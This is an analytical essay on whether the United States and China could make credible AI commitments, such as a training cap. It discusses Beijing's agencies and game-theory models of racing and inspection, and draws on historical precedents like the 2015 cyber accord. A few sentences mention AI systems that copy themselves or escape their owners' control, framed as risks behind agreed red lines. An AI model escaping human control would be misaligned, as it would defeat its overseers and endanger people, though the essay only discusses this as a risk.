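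### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials can explore a deal more freely because they do not claim to be making one. Diplomats call talks "Track II" when only private individuals take part, and "Track 1.5" when officials join them unofficially. The dialogue that Craig Mundie co-chairs is Track II. People at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in late August also discussed AI guardrails, according to Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who took part.

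The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading researchers from China and Western countries since October 2023. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, signed a list of red lines. Two of the red lines were that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and that none should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. The researchers could agree on this wording within days because it bound neither government.

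They can promise to publish a test, run it in both countries or take an idea to officials at home, but they cannot promise that a company will cancel a training run or that a government will punish a company. A researcher at a frontier company cannot even promise to share its unpublished results, because the company owns them and export law may forbid her to discuss them with Chinese colleagues.

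Private citizens have occasionally achieved something more practical. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, and American scientists had them running that summer. This weakened the argument that the Soviet Union would never allow monitoring on its territory. It did not commit the Reagan administration to a test ban, and the United States went on testing. In a similar AI project, American and Chinese researchers might test the same openly published model and compare their findings without revealing any company's secrets.

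### Models that anyone can download

Any promise would be hardest to keep for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on a suitable computer. MacCarthy and Schonander note that users can also alter the model, which makes its original safeguards hard to preserve. Anthropic could disable Fable because people reached it through the company's servers. If Anthropic had published the weights, Lutnick's letter would have had no effect on the copies people had downloaded.

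Even a limited release can be irreversible. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. The government had faced a similar problem with encryption, which it once controlled as a weapon. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996, by which time people all over the world were using PGP.

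American law gives the government little power to stop companies from publishing model weights. The June order rules out using its testing scheme as a compulsory licence, and export rules generally do not cover software that its maker has made freely available. The administration's AI Action Plan also encourages open models. Congress could forbid companies to publish the weights of models above a certain level of ability, but a developer would probably argue in court that publishing them is protected speech.

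If Washington promised China it would keep dangerous models away from criminals, the checks would have to come before developers published the models' weights. Testers would need to examine each model without its safeguards, since users could remove them. A developer could then offer the model through its own servers for six months, watch how people misused it, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. This would catch some dangers, but not those that appeared after users had connected the model to new tools or trained it further.

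The delay would also hurt developers that want others to build on their models. If only American companies delayed publication, the protection would last until a foreign developer published a comparable model. That might take about seven months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones.

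## Who could commit China

The foreign developer most likely to publish a comparable model is Chinese, so Washington would want Beijing to restrain its companies too. This would be easier in some ways than committing the United States, because China's leaders face no opposition in the legislature and can give companies orders. But those orders have to pass through agencies with different interests, and foreigners see little of that process.

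### Who speaks for Beijing

In early May 2026 Bessent was leading the American preparations, but Beijing had not yet chosen his counterpart, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). Liao Min, a vice finance minister, had been involved for China until then, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. In September one of Chen's sources thought Vice Premier He Lifeng could lead the talks. The source said Beijing might also consider Ding Xuexiang, who outranks him and coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors.

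Beijing kept AI within the trade talks by choosing He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) gives his official role as "Chinese lead person for China-U.S. economic and trade affairs". After the September meeting, China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would stay in the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). His authority to speak on AI therefore comes from a trade mandate, as Bessent's does.

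The vice premier has known Xi since they worked together in Xiamen in the 1980s. Fortune (2025) reported that some observers thought he lacked the international experience of his predecessor, Liu He, but that he had brought a team with decades of trade experience. The team included Liao and Li Chenggang, the trade negotiator. None of the three is known for work on AI.

The foreign ministry, which led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, can state China's principles but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Its diplomats may not know what other parts of the state are doing. When China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test in January 2007, the ministry took 12 days to confirm it, and some American officials suspected the military had not told the diplomats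 beforehand.

Seth Center, one of the American leaders in Geneva, said the Chinese were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage", in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He was describing his opponents, so his account may be one-sided. Still, diplomats with no power over China's AI agencies could have offered little else. Center also thinks that since then more Chinese researchers have come to take the risks seriously, the leaders have begun to discuss them more openly, and China has gained confidence from having several capable models.

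Asia Society says Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, "could become a key player" in the dialogue. He ranks fifth on the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven-man group at the top of the Communist Party. He also belongs to the Party commissions on national security and cyberspace, so a regulator's warning about a dangerous model could reach Xi quickly through him. There is no public report that he leads the talks or has taken part in them.

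### How far Xi's word binds

A promise from Xi would meet fewer obstacles at home than one from Trump. Formally, China's cabinet concludes treaties, and the standing committee of the legislature decides whether to ratify the important ones. But the Party controls both bodies, and Xi leads the Party, the state and the armed forces. The Party also picks ministers, provincial leaders and senior judges, so officials who ignored Xi would risk their careers and perhaps their freedom.

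If Xi promised the five-year cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training runs, he would not need 67 votes, unlike a US president seeking the Senate's consent to a treaty. A Chinese developer that sued over the cap would almost certainly lose, because the law that lets Chinese companies sue government agencies excludes acts of state in foreign affairs.

Xi might also stay in office for the whole five years. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi, who is 73, has named no successor. But if he changed his mind, no court or opposition party could hold him to the promise. A successor could drop it just as easily, whereas repealing an American law takes an act of Congress.

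This concentration of power also limits the negotiators. In July the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said diplomacy between the two leaders plays an "irreplaceable strategic guiding role", according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). Once Xi has approved a position, He Lifeng can state it with confidence, but he has little room to improvise if Bessent makes an unexpected offer.

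Foreigners often cannot tell why Beijing has or has not acted. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but its legislature still has not ratified it. Beijing is probably waiting for the United States to ratify it first, and the legislature is unlikely to be defying the leadership. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 after a public debate and a recorded vote.

Orders to companies can be just as hard to see. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips. It published no order, and the press learned of it from unnamed sources. If Xi enforced a training cap in the same way, developers might obey within days, but American officials would struggle to learn whether the order had exceptions or was still in force a year later.

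### Who can test a model and who can stop a company

The table combines Asia Society's account of China's AI agencies with their general legal powers.

| Body | Main interest in AI | Can it test frontier models? | Can it make a company stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Online content, algorithms and data | Partly, with help from a national cyber emergency centre | Yes, for services offered to the public |
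| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards | Through affiliated institutes | Partly, through telecoms licences |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Planning, investment and data centres | No | Partly, by blocking projects and some deals |
| Science ministry | Research and innovation | Not as a regulator | No, but it can withhold funding |
| Public security and state security ministries | Cybercrime, infrastructure and espionage | They have cyber experts, but little is public about their work on AI models | Yes, on security grounds |
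| Armed forces | Military use | Probably, for their own purposes | Only on their own projects |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Research and contact with foreign experts | Not itself, but several members can | No |

The association, known as CnAISDA, appeared in February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris. Unlike CAISI, it is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. The United States put another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List in 2025, so American officials might find it awkward to work with the academy.

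These testers have good relations with Chinese developers. But Asia Society finds no sign that they work as closely with those companies as CAISI does with American ones, or that they have arrangements with the police to test models under classified conditions. If Bessent offered to send CAISI's staff to compare methods, Beijing would first have to decide which institute should meet them and what its staff could say. Asia Society hopes the talks will push China to concentrate testing in a smaller group with more authority.

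The agencies with power have competing priorities. The Cyberspace Administration looks for content and security problems, while the NDRC wants data centres built. Since the 2022 Party congress, Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. Ding oversees science and economic planning, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing manages industry, and He Lifeng still has allies at the NDRC, which he ran from 2017 to 2023. The trade team therefore could not by itself settle a disagreement between the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry.

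It has even less power over the armed forces, which follow AI through a separate system. Since 2018, small military groups in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen have looked for commercial breakthroughs that soldiers could use. Only Xi, who chairs the Central Military Commission, commands both these groups and the civilian ministries, so a Chinese promise about human control of weapons would have to come from him.

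### What the registration rules cover

China's government can hold up the launch of an AI service, a power the American government lacks. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company has to pass a security assessment and file its model with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Companies have done this for hundreds of services. The regulator can also order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

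But the assessment was not written mainly for the dangers of frontier AI. Much of it concerns political content, discrimination and personal data. Under technical guidelines from 2024, a developer should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. A model could pass by refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and still be able to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software.

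The rules also apply only once a company offers a model to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the imagined cap, and use it for its own research without filing anything. The filing system does not limit training and might not reveal such a run.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to the subjects of the talks. The 2025 version covers cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, and it introduced a system for grading risks. Asia Society calls it a natural reference for technical talks. American and Chinese experts could separately grade the same ten hypothetical incidents and compare the results. But Beijing would need new rules before its regulators could punish a company for ignoring a grade.

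### Whether Chinese companies would obey

Several examples support the view that Beijing can make Chinese companies comply with an agreement. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares worth more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. The state also has representatives inside some companies. Many private technology companies have Communist Party committees, and in 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and received a seat on its board.

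The case of Didi, a ride-hailing company, is less clear. The internet regulator reportedly suggested that Didi delay its sale of shares in New York in June 2021 until it had checked the security of its data. Didi went ahead, and within days the regulator ordered app stores to remove its main app. A year later, the regulator fined the company about $1.2 billion. Other companies surely noticed the punishment, but it came after the sale, and acting that late could be too late to prevent harm from a dangerous AI model.

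Companies also resist quietly when an order threatens something valuable. The National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, is trying to open up the data that large technology companies keep to themselves. According to Asia Society, its early attempts to find out what data they held met resistance. A developer might be just as reluctant to give officials a complete list of its chips and training runs, especially if it had obtained some chips in breach of American export controls.

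Local governments could help AI companies hide data centres. Their leaders want investment, jobs and tax revenue, and cities including Shanghai subsidise the computing power that AI companies use. China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a useful precedent because mining, in which computers race to solve puzzles for a reward, also fills buildings with specialised chips and uses a lot of electricity. After Beijing ordered a crackdown in May 2021, researchers at the University of Cambridge recorded no mining in China in July and August, but in September they measured China's share at about 22% of the world total. They thought many miners had kept working and hidden behind foreign internet connections.

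A frontier training run would be harder to conceal than a few rooms of cryptocurrency mining machines, because it needs thousands of chips working together and would involve a small number of well-known companies. Beijing could probably enforce a training cap if Xi cared enough to keep checking. Local officials would have more reason to ignore violations if they thought the cap was mainly meant to please Washington.

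Chinese developers' practice of publishing their model weights is a different problem. The Chinese government could order DeepSeek or Moonshot AI to stop without facing a free-speech lawsuit, but copies already abroad would stay in use. China would also give up an advantage. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that cheap or free Chinese models attract developers around the world, who may then also adopt Chinese tools and cloud services.

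China can therefore keep promises more easily than the United States when they involve a few large companies and actions officials can see, such as launching a service in China. Its advantage is smaller for training inside a company or a military laboratory, and largely disappears for models people have already downloaded.

### What Chinese analysts say about the talks

Chinese scholars who write about the dialogue mostly support it. They do not speak for the government, but they help shape the debate in China. They can criticise Washington more freely than they can criticise Beijing. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, a newsletter post from May, collects several of their views.

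Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to build on the Lima statement about nuclear weapons by inviting Britain, France and Russia to join it. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants China and the United States to agree on red lines instead. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that his colleague Xiao Qian considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow tasks, such as joint exercises in which officials practise responding to an AI accident.

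Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that both sides should exchange incident reports and testing methods, but that China would not accept "being folded passively" into a system of risk assessment that the United States had defined alone. She also warns against using security as a reason to restrict civilian AI or open models. Under her position, China could agree to a shared definition of a serious incident, but would not promise to follow whatever threshold CAISI chose.

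The analysts' main doubt about the United States is whether its policies will match its words. On 15 May, according to a Fudan University analysis, Trump said that chip controls "didn't come up" with Xi, then said they had. The analysis calls chips the test of both sides' sincerity that is easiest to verify. It also interprets Bessent's plan for the talks as restricting criminals and terrorists but not governments.

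Writing in early September, Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington did the opposite before Shenzhen with its rule on remote access to chips. Xiao also criticised Beijing for not publicly saying what it wanted from the serious technical discussions it had called for. As a result, she wrote, the United States was shaping much of the agenda.

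Wu Xinbo of Fudan University is more confident about Trump himself. He told Global Times after the Shenzhen meeting that Republican losses in the midterms had not changed the president's basic approach to China, and that officials now had to put the leaders' understandings into practice. That reassurance lasts only until Trump's term ends in January 2029, and it depends on his officials agreeing among themselves.

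Another Chinese demand is for disclosure. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, according to Asia Society. Officials in Washington can easily hear this as a request for American technology. Since American companies have the strongest models, they would in practice have to disclose their risks first. The request is reasonable where a model could harm people in China, and Anthropic could describe the kinds of attack Mythos can carry out without handing over the model.

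Beijing would then have to ask its own companies for the same. Chen reported that Chinese developers had recently presented products they compared to Mythos, and that a blog linked to state media had called for any limits on frontier AI to apply equally to both countries' models. Under equal treatment, Moonshot AI or DeepSeek would also have to tell foreigners what its strongest model could do, which China's registration rules do not require.

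## When a promise between rivals can be believed

Even if Trump and Xi could both make their companies obey the five-year cap on training runs, each would still have to judge whether the other would keep it once breaking it became tempting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a credible commitment as a pledge that adversaries believe a country will uphold. Game theorists add the stricter requirement that keeping the pledge be in the country's interest when the time comes to act on it, not only when it signs.

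### A game with two choices

In this example, each country either restrains its AI developers or lets them race. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff, and the second is China's.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise alone doesn't solve the problem, because a government that believed its rival's promise could still get 4 by racing.

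*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result with a formula that defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone always loses security by this measure. But the formula leaves out disasters that would hurt both countries, and including them changes the payoffs.

Suppose that if either country races, a disaster follows with probability p and each country loses D. Racing by either one then lowers both countries' expected payoffs by pD. If China restrains, the United States still gets 3 by restraining, but racing now gives it 4 − pD, so restraint is the better reply once pD exceeds 1. For instance, a 10% chance of losing 20 makes pD equal to 2, which leaves a lone racer with an expected payoff of 2.

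If China races, the United States faces the same risk of disaster whether it restrains or races. It gets −pD by restraining and 1 − pD by racing, so racing is better by 1 however bad the disaster would be. The game now has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries restrain and one in which both race.

The choice between them depends on trust. If the United States puts the probability that China will show restraint at r, restraint is the better choice when r × pD is greater than 1. With pD at 1.25, the United States would have to be more than 80% confident that China will show restraint. With pD at 5, it would need to be more than 20% confident.

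*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this situation a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. The paper starts from the assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. A rival that expected such a system might attack the data centres before it was finished. People who accept the assumption therefore have strong reasons to fear the race. The argument is weaker for a government that expects AI to bring large but ordinary advantages, because that government may put pD below 1.

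The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If the second racer added an expected loss of more than 1, a country would be better off holding back even while its rival raced. This might be true if two hurried projects were much more likely to go wrong than one.

### Catching a cheat in time

Suppose again that pD is zero, so neither country fears a disaster. The two agree to show restraint, and each watches the other. A country that cheats is caught in time with probability q, in which case both race. The cheat gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, or 4 − 3q on average. Restraint gives 3, so cheating is the worse choice when q exceeds one third.

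The threshold is the extra gain from successful cheating divided by what a cheat loses by being caught, here (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or 33%. It rises with the prize, so if a lone racer could win a lasting lead worth 13, the threshold would be 10 / 12, or 83%. Fear of a disaster lowers the threshold, to 20% when pD is 0.4.

Discovering a violation helps only if the other side can still respond. Finding a secret training run is no better than missing it if the finished model has already given the cheater a decisive lead. The other side must also want to respond, and in this game it does, because it gets 1 from joining the race and 0 from continued restraint.

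The model leaves out a lot. It treats each country as a single decision-maker, although companies build the AI systems and officials disagree. It assumes that each government knows how the other values every outcome, but US officials can only guess how much Xi fears losing control of AI. It also ignores false alarms. If monitors had a 5% chance each year of wrongly reporting a breach, a five-year agreement between two honest countries would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

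The countries also choose only once. If they played every year, a cheat would gain 1 in the first year and then lose 2 in every later year of mutual racing, so restraint could be the better choice even if nobody caught the cheat until the year ended. Trading partners often keep their word for this reason. Repetition deters cheating less if the first successful breach could settle the contest permanently.

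### Why a shift in power makes promises hard to believe

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One reason is that they conceal or exaggerate their strength and resolve to get better terms. Another is that one side may be unable to make a credible promise to keep the settlement.

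Suppose two equally strong countries dispute something worth 100. War would cost each 20, so each can expect 30 from fighting and would prefer an even split. But suppose one will soon have AI that would let it win a war 95% of the time. It could then expect 75 from fighting, and would accept no less in a settlement, whatever it had promised before. Its rival would be left with at most 25, and might prefer to fight now for 30. The rising country would gain by promising to keep the even split, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep that promise.

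*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two reasons to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of the commitment problem. Patell and Guest are less certain, because they think rivals may doubt that AI can make a country dominant, that the United States is close to such dominance, or that Americans would use it to destroy another state. Even modest reassurance might keep a rival with those doubts from attacking.

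Fearon's argument implies that a promise to stay below a training cap would be much easier to believe than a promise to win the AI race and then share the benefits. If both countries stayed below the cap, neither would have to rely on a winner's goodwill. The winner of a race would have to keep its promise when it had least to fear.

### How competitors cut safety

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of a race to build powerful AI, in which teams can go faster by being less safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model's rules. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If there is a disaster, every team gets nothing.

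Suppose one team has a capability of 0.6 and the other 0.5. If both choose full safety, their scores are −0.4 and −0.5, and the stronger team wins. The weaker team can take the lead by cutting its safety to 0.85, which raises its score to −0.35. If the safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, everyone now faces a 15% risk. The stronger team can regain the lead by cutting its safety to 0.9, which gives the weaker team a reason to cut again.

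Teams in an AI race may take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes as an information hazard. A team that knows it is just behind also knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. The paper's model contains no agreement, so it gives no reason to avoid checking one. But inspectors checking whether a rival is obeying a cap may also learn how close the race is.

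### What inspections can give away

Countries seldom escape an arms race by letting inspectors in, even when detection could deter cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a war. If any access that would prove compliance would also expose too much, there can be no agreement, even between countries that would have kept it.

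After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that its motive was fear that the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, rather than a wish to hide weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the building of large warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

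In the game, an honest country gains 2 by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint. If inspections exposed secrets worth more than 2, it would refuse them and race. A workable agreement therefore needs inspections that catch more than a third of cheats but expose secrets worth less than 2.

Inspectors looking for a forbidden training run in an American data centre might learn how American companies train their models, or see computers the military uses. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Today's frontier developers don't fit that description well, because they use the same kinds of chips, and often the same companies' data centres, for research and for ordinary customers.

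### Signals that cost something

A government can make its intentions easier to believe by doing something that an insincere government would find burdensome. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes four kinds of these "costly signals" and applies them to AI.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
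| Sunk costs | At the start | Building large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Over time, while it keeps the commitment | Continuing to account for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may recover them later | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

Trump's undefined "joint guardrails" constrain him only slightly, because nobody could easily accuse him of breaking them. A precise public promise would expose him to more criticism if he broke it. Even then, Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from the breach.

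Powerful AI creates two further difficulties. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. Suppose Washington deposited $100 billion with a neutral bank and agreed to forfeit the money if it broke the training cap. That would be a serious penalty today, but a small one if the forbidden model could make the country several trillion dollars richer. An aggressive government might pay the deposit, behave well until it had the model and then give up the money.

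They call the other difficulty the type shift problem, meaning that a government's aims may change. Elections can change them in the United States, and gaining power might change them in any country. Beijing would learn little about Trump's successor from a signal that accurately showed Trump's intentions in 2027, and perhaps not much about how Trump himself would act if he later had a decisive advantage. Measures that reduce what a future government would gain by cheating are more useful here than evidence of sincerity, but they are harder to arrange.

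### Newer models of the race

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country can either race, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, and a catastrophe can be worse for it than losing to its rival. If the expected damage is great enough, both countries pause out of self-interest. If it is too small, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. If the damage is between these levels, either each country pauses only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it.

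The model shows that a moratorium can be rational, but not that Washington or Beijing fears AI enough to want one. Roussel and colleagues infer that fear is growing from open letters, government actions and opinion polls, which are weak evidence about what Trump or Xi believes. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

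*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that if arriving first brings a large enough advantage, competitors race however great the shared catastrophe would be. Both results can hold. In the two-by-two game, too, fear of a disaster makes it sensible for a country to hold back if its rival does, but doesn't stop a country that expects its rival to race.

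This can change when rivals can watch and respond to each other's moves over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Danger begins when the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, the companies race. When it is moderate, they may either race or hold back, and when it is high, racing without limit is no longer stable. Holding back becomes harder if companies can hide new abilities until they release a model, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model is about profit-seeking companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

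In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will never stop. If the companies think this likely, they both race until disaster strikes. If they trust each other a good deal, they will probably stop. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can do harm, because each company wants to see the other stop first and loses less by waiting when it gets the news sooner. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. A slow or partial monitoring system between Washington and Beijing might therefore encourage each to wait for the other.

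The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to a US-China pause. In it, one country leads and the other is six months behind. Each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating successfully, 1 from a mutual race, and 0.6 from waiting while the other races. By the same formula as before, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating.

But that chance becomes harder to achieve as the pause goes on, because the countries keep installing chips. In Gan's example, their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waited two years to cheat, it would need less than six. Inspectors would have to work faster and at greater expense, and after about 19 months the inspections would cost more than the agreement was worth. Halving the cost of inspections would extend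 the pause to about 32 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

More evenly matched countries would have even less time. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. No pause in these examples lasts five years, so to sustain a five-year cap, the countries would need cheaper inspections, a faster way to respond, or slower growth in the number of chips. Gan also finds that a commitment to do equal amounts of safety research could extend the main example from 19 to about 25 months, because the agreement would then be worth more to both countries.

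Gan's dates depend on invented payoffs, so they are not forecasts. At the 32% threshold, 68% of attempts to cheat would still succeed. Cheating would be a bad bet on average, but that would hardly reassure a president who thought one success could be decisive. A race can also be too dangerous for deterrence to work. Under Gan's worst risk estimates, if the leader caught the follower cheating in the first six months of the pause, it would rather keep waiting than resume development. The follower would know this and so would not fear punishment.

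*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement by how much a country would improve its chance of winning by being the first to break it. Verification helps even if it cannot physically stop a breach, because it makes a large lead harder to build.

### The cyber accord of 2015

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying between governments. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported on 72 hacking groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found that the number of networks these groups were actively compromising had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten.

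The accord can explain only part of the decline, because FireEye dated the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents met. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under closer control. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, and by the summer of 2015 Washington was preparing sanctions. Some hacking groups may also have become better at hiding. Xi's promise was in line with reforms he was already making, and the United States was threatening a specific penalty.

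The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said Chinese hacking had gone well beyond what the accord allowed. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less goodwill to lose by breaking the accord.

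This case closely resembles AI. The attackers could deny working for the state, and victims often discovered the theft only after they had lost their secrets. Whether a theft broke the accord also depended on its purpose. If Chinese intelligence stole an American model, it could claim a national security purpose. A numerical cap on training would be easier to judge, although a government might still conceal a breach.

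On the day of the accord, Xi also said China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018 China had reportedly placed missiles on three of its outposts there. Xi had not defined "militarise", and Washington had set no penalty for breaking the pledge. China maintained that its installations were defensive.

### The Phase One trade deal

In January 2020 China signed an agreement to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, for a total of $502 billion. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics found that China bought only 57% of that total and none of the extra $200 billion.

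The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, especially in travel, and Boeing's best-selling airliner was grounded for much of the period. Bown also thought from the start that the targets were unrealistic. China did better on promises that suited its own plans, such as opening its financial markets to foreign companies.

Anyone could see from the monthly trade figures that China was behind on its purchases. The agreement allowed the United States to respond with tariffs if consultations failed. But Washington already had tariffs on most Chinese goods, and the Biden administration imposed no new ones for the missed purchases. Trump's officials opened a formal investigation only in October 2025, almost four years after the deadline. In the game's terms, the chance of discovery was nearly 100%, but the chance of punishment in time was close to zero.

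An AI agreement could fail the same way. If an inspector proved that a Chinese company had exceeded the training cap by 5%, Washington might not want to restart a race over it. A small penalty agreed beforehand, such as a month's delay to the company's next training run, would be easier to carry out than a threat to abandon the whole agreement.

### The talks China suspended in 2022

China has sometimes kept its promises. In December 2018 Xi told Trump that China would control every drug in the fentanyl family, and the rule took effect the following May. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the United States fell sharply. Many Chinese suppliers then switched to selling the ingredients to producers in Mexico, so the government had kept its promise without solving the problem. A cap on AI training could similarly move work abroad.

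An unrelated dispute later interrupted cooperation on drugs. On 5 August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled three series of military meetings and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including drugs and climate change. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met that November, but military contacts and cooperation on drugs did not resume until the two met again at Woodside a year later. In July 2024 China also suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

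China had never made a binding promise to continue these talks whatever the United States did. Suspending them was an easy way to show anger, because China lost little and the Americans wanted the meetings. China could suspend the SI Dialogue in the same way, and it could leave the incident channel unanswered, as has happened with earlier hotlines.

A suspension would do more damage if the two countries had agreed to a training cap. Missing a meeting on testing methods gives neither side an advantage, but keeping inspectors out for six months might give a country that was cheating enough time to catch up. The countries could agree that inspections would continue during disputes over Taiwan or trade, and that refusing them would release the other side from the cap.

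### The agreements the United States left

American presidents can leave most agreements easily, and Trump has done so several times. His exits from the Paris climate agreement show how restraint can continue after the United States leaves. The United States and China formally joined together in September 2016. Trump took the United States out in November 2020, Biden brought it back three months later, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. China stayed in throughout. Each country sets its own target under the agreement, and China had its own reasons to build solar panels and electric cars. Safety tests that a country finds useful could survive an American withdrawal in the same way, but a burdensome cap on AI training probably could not.

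The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted much longer. Under the 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspectors checked the work. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials believed the tests had begun as early as 2008. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

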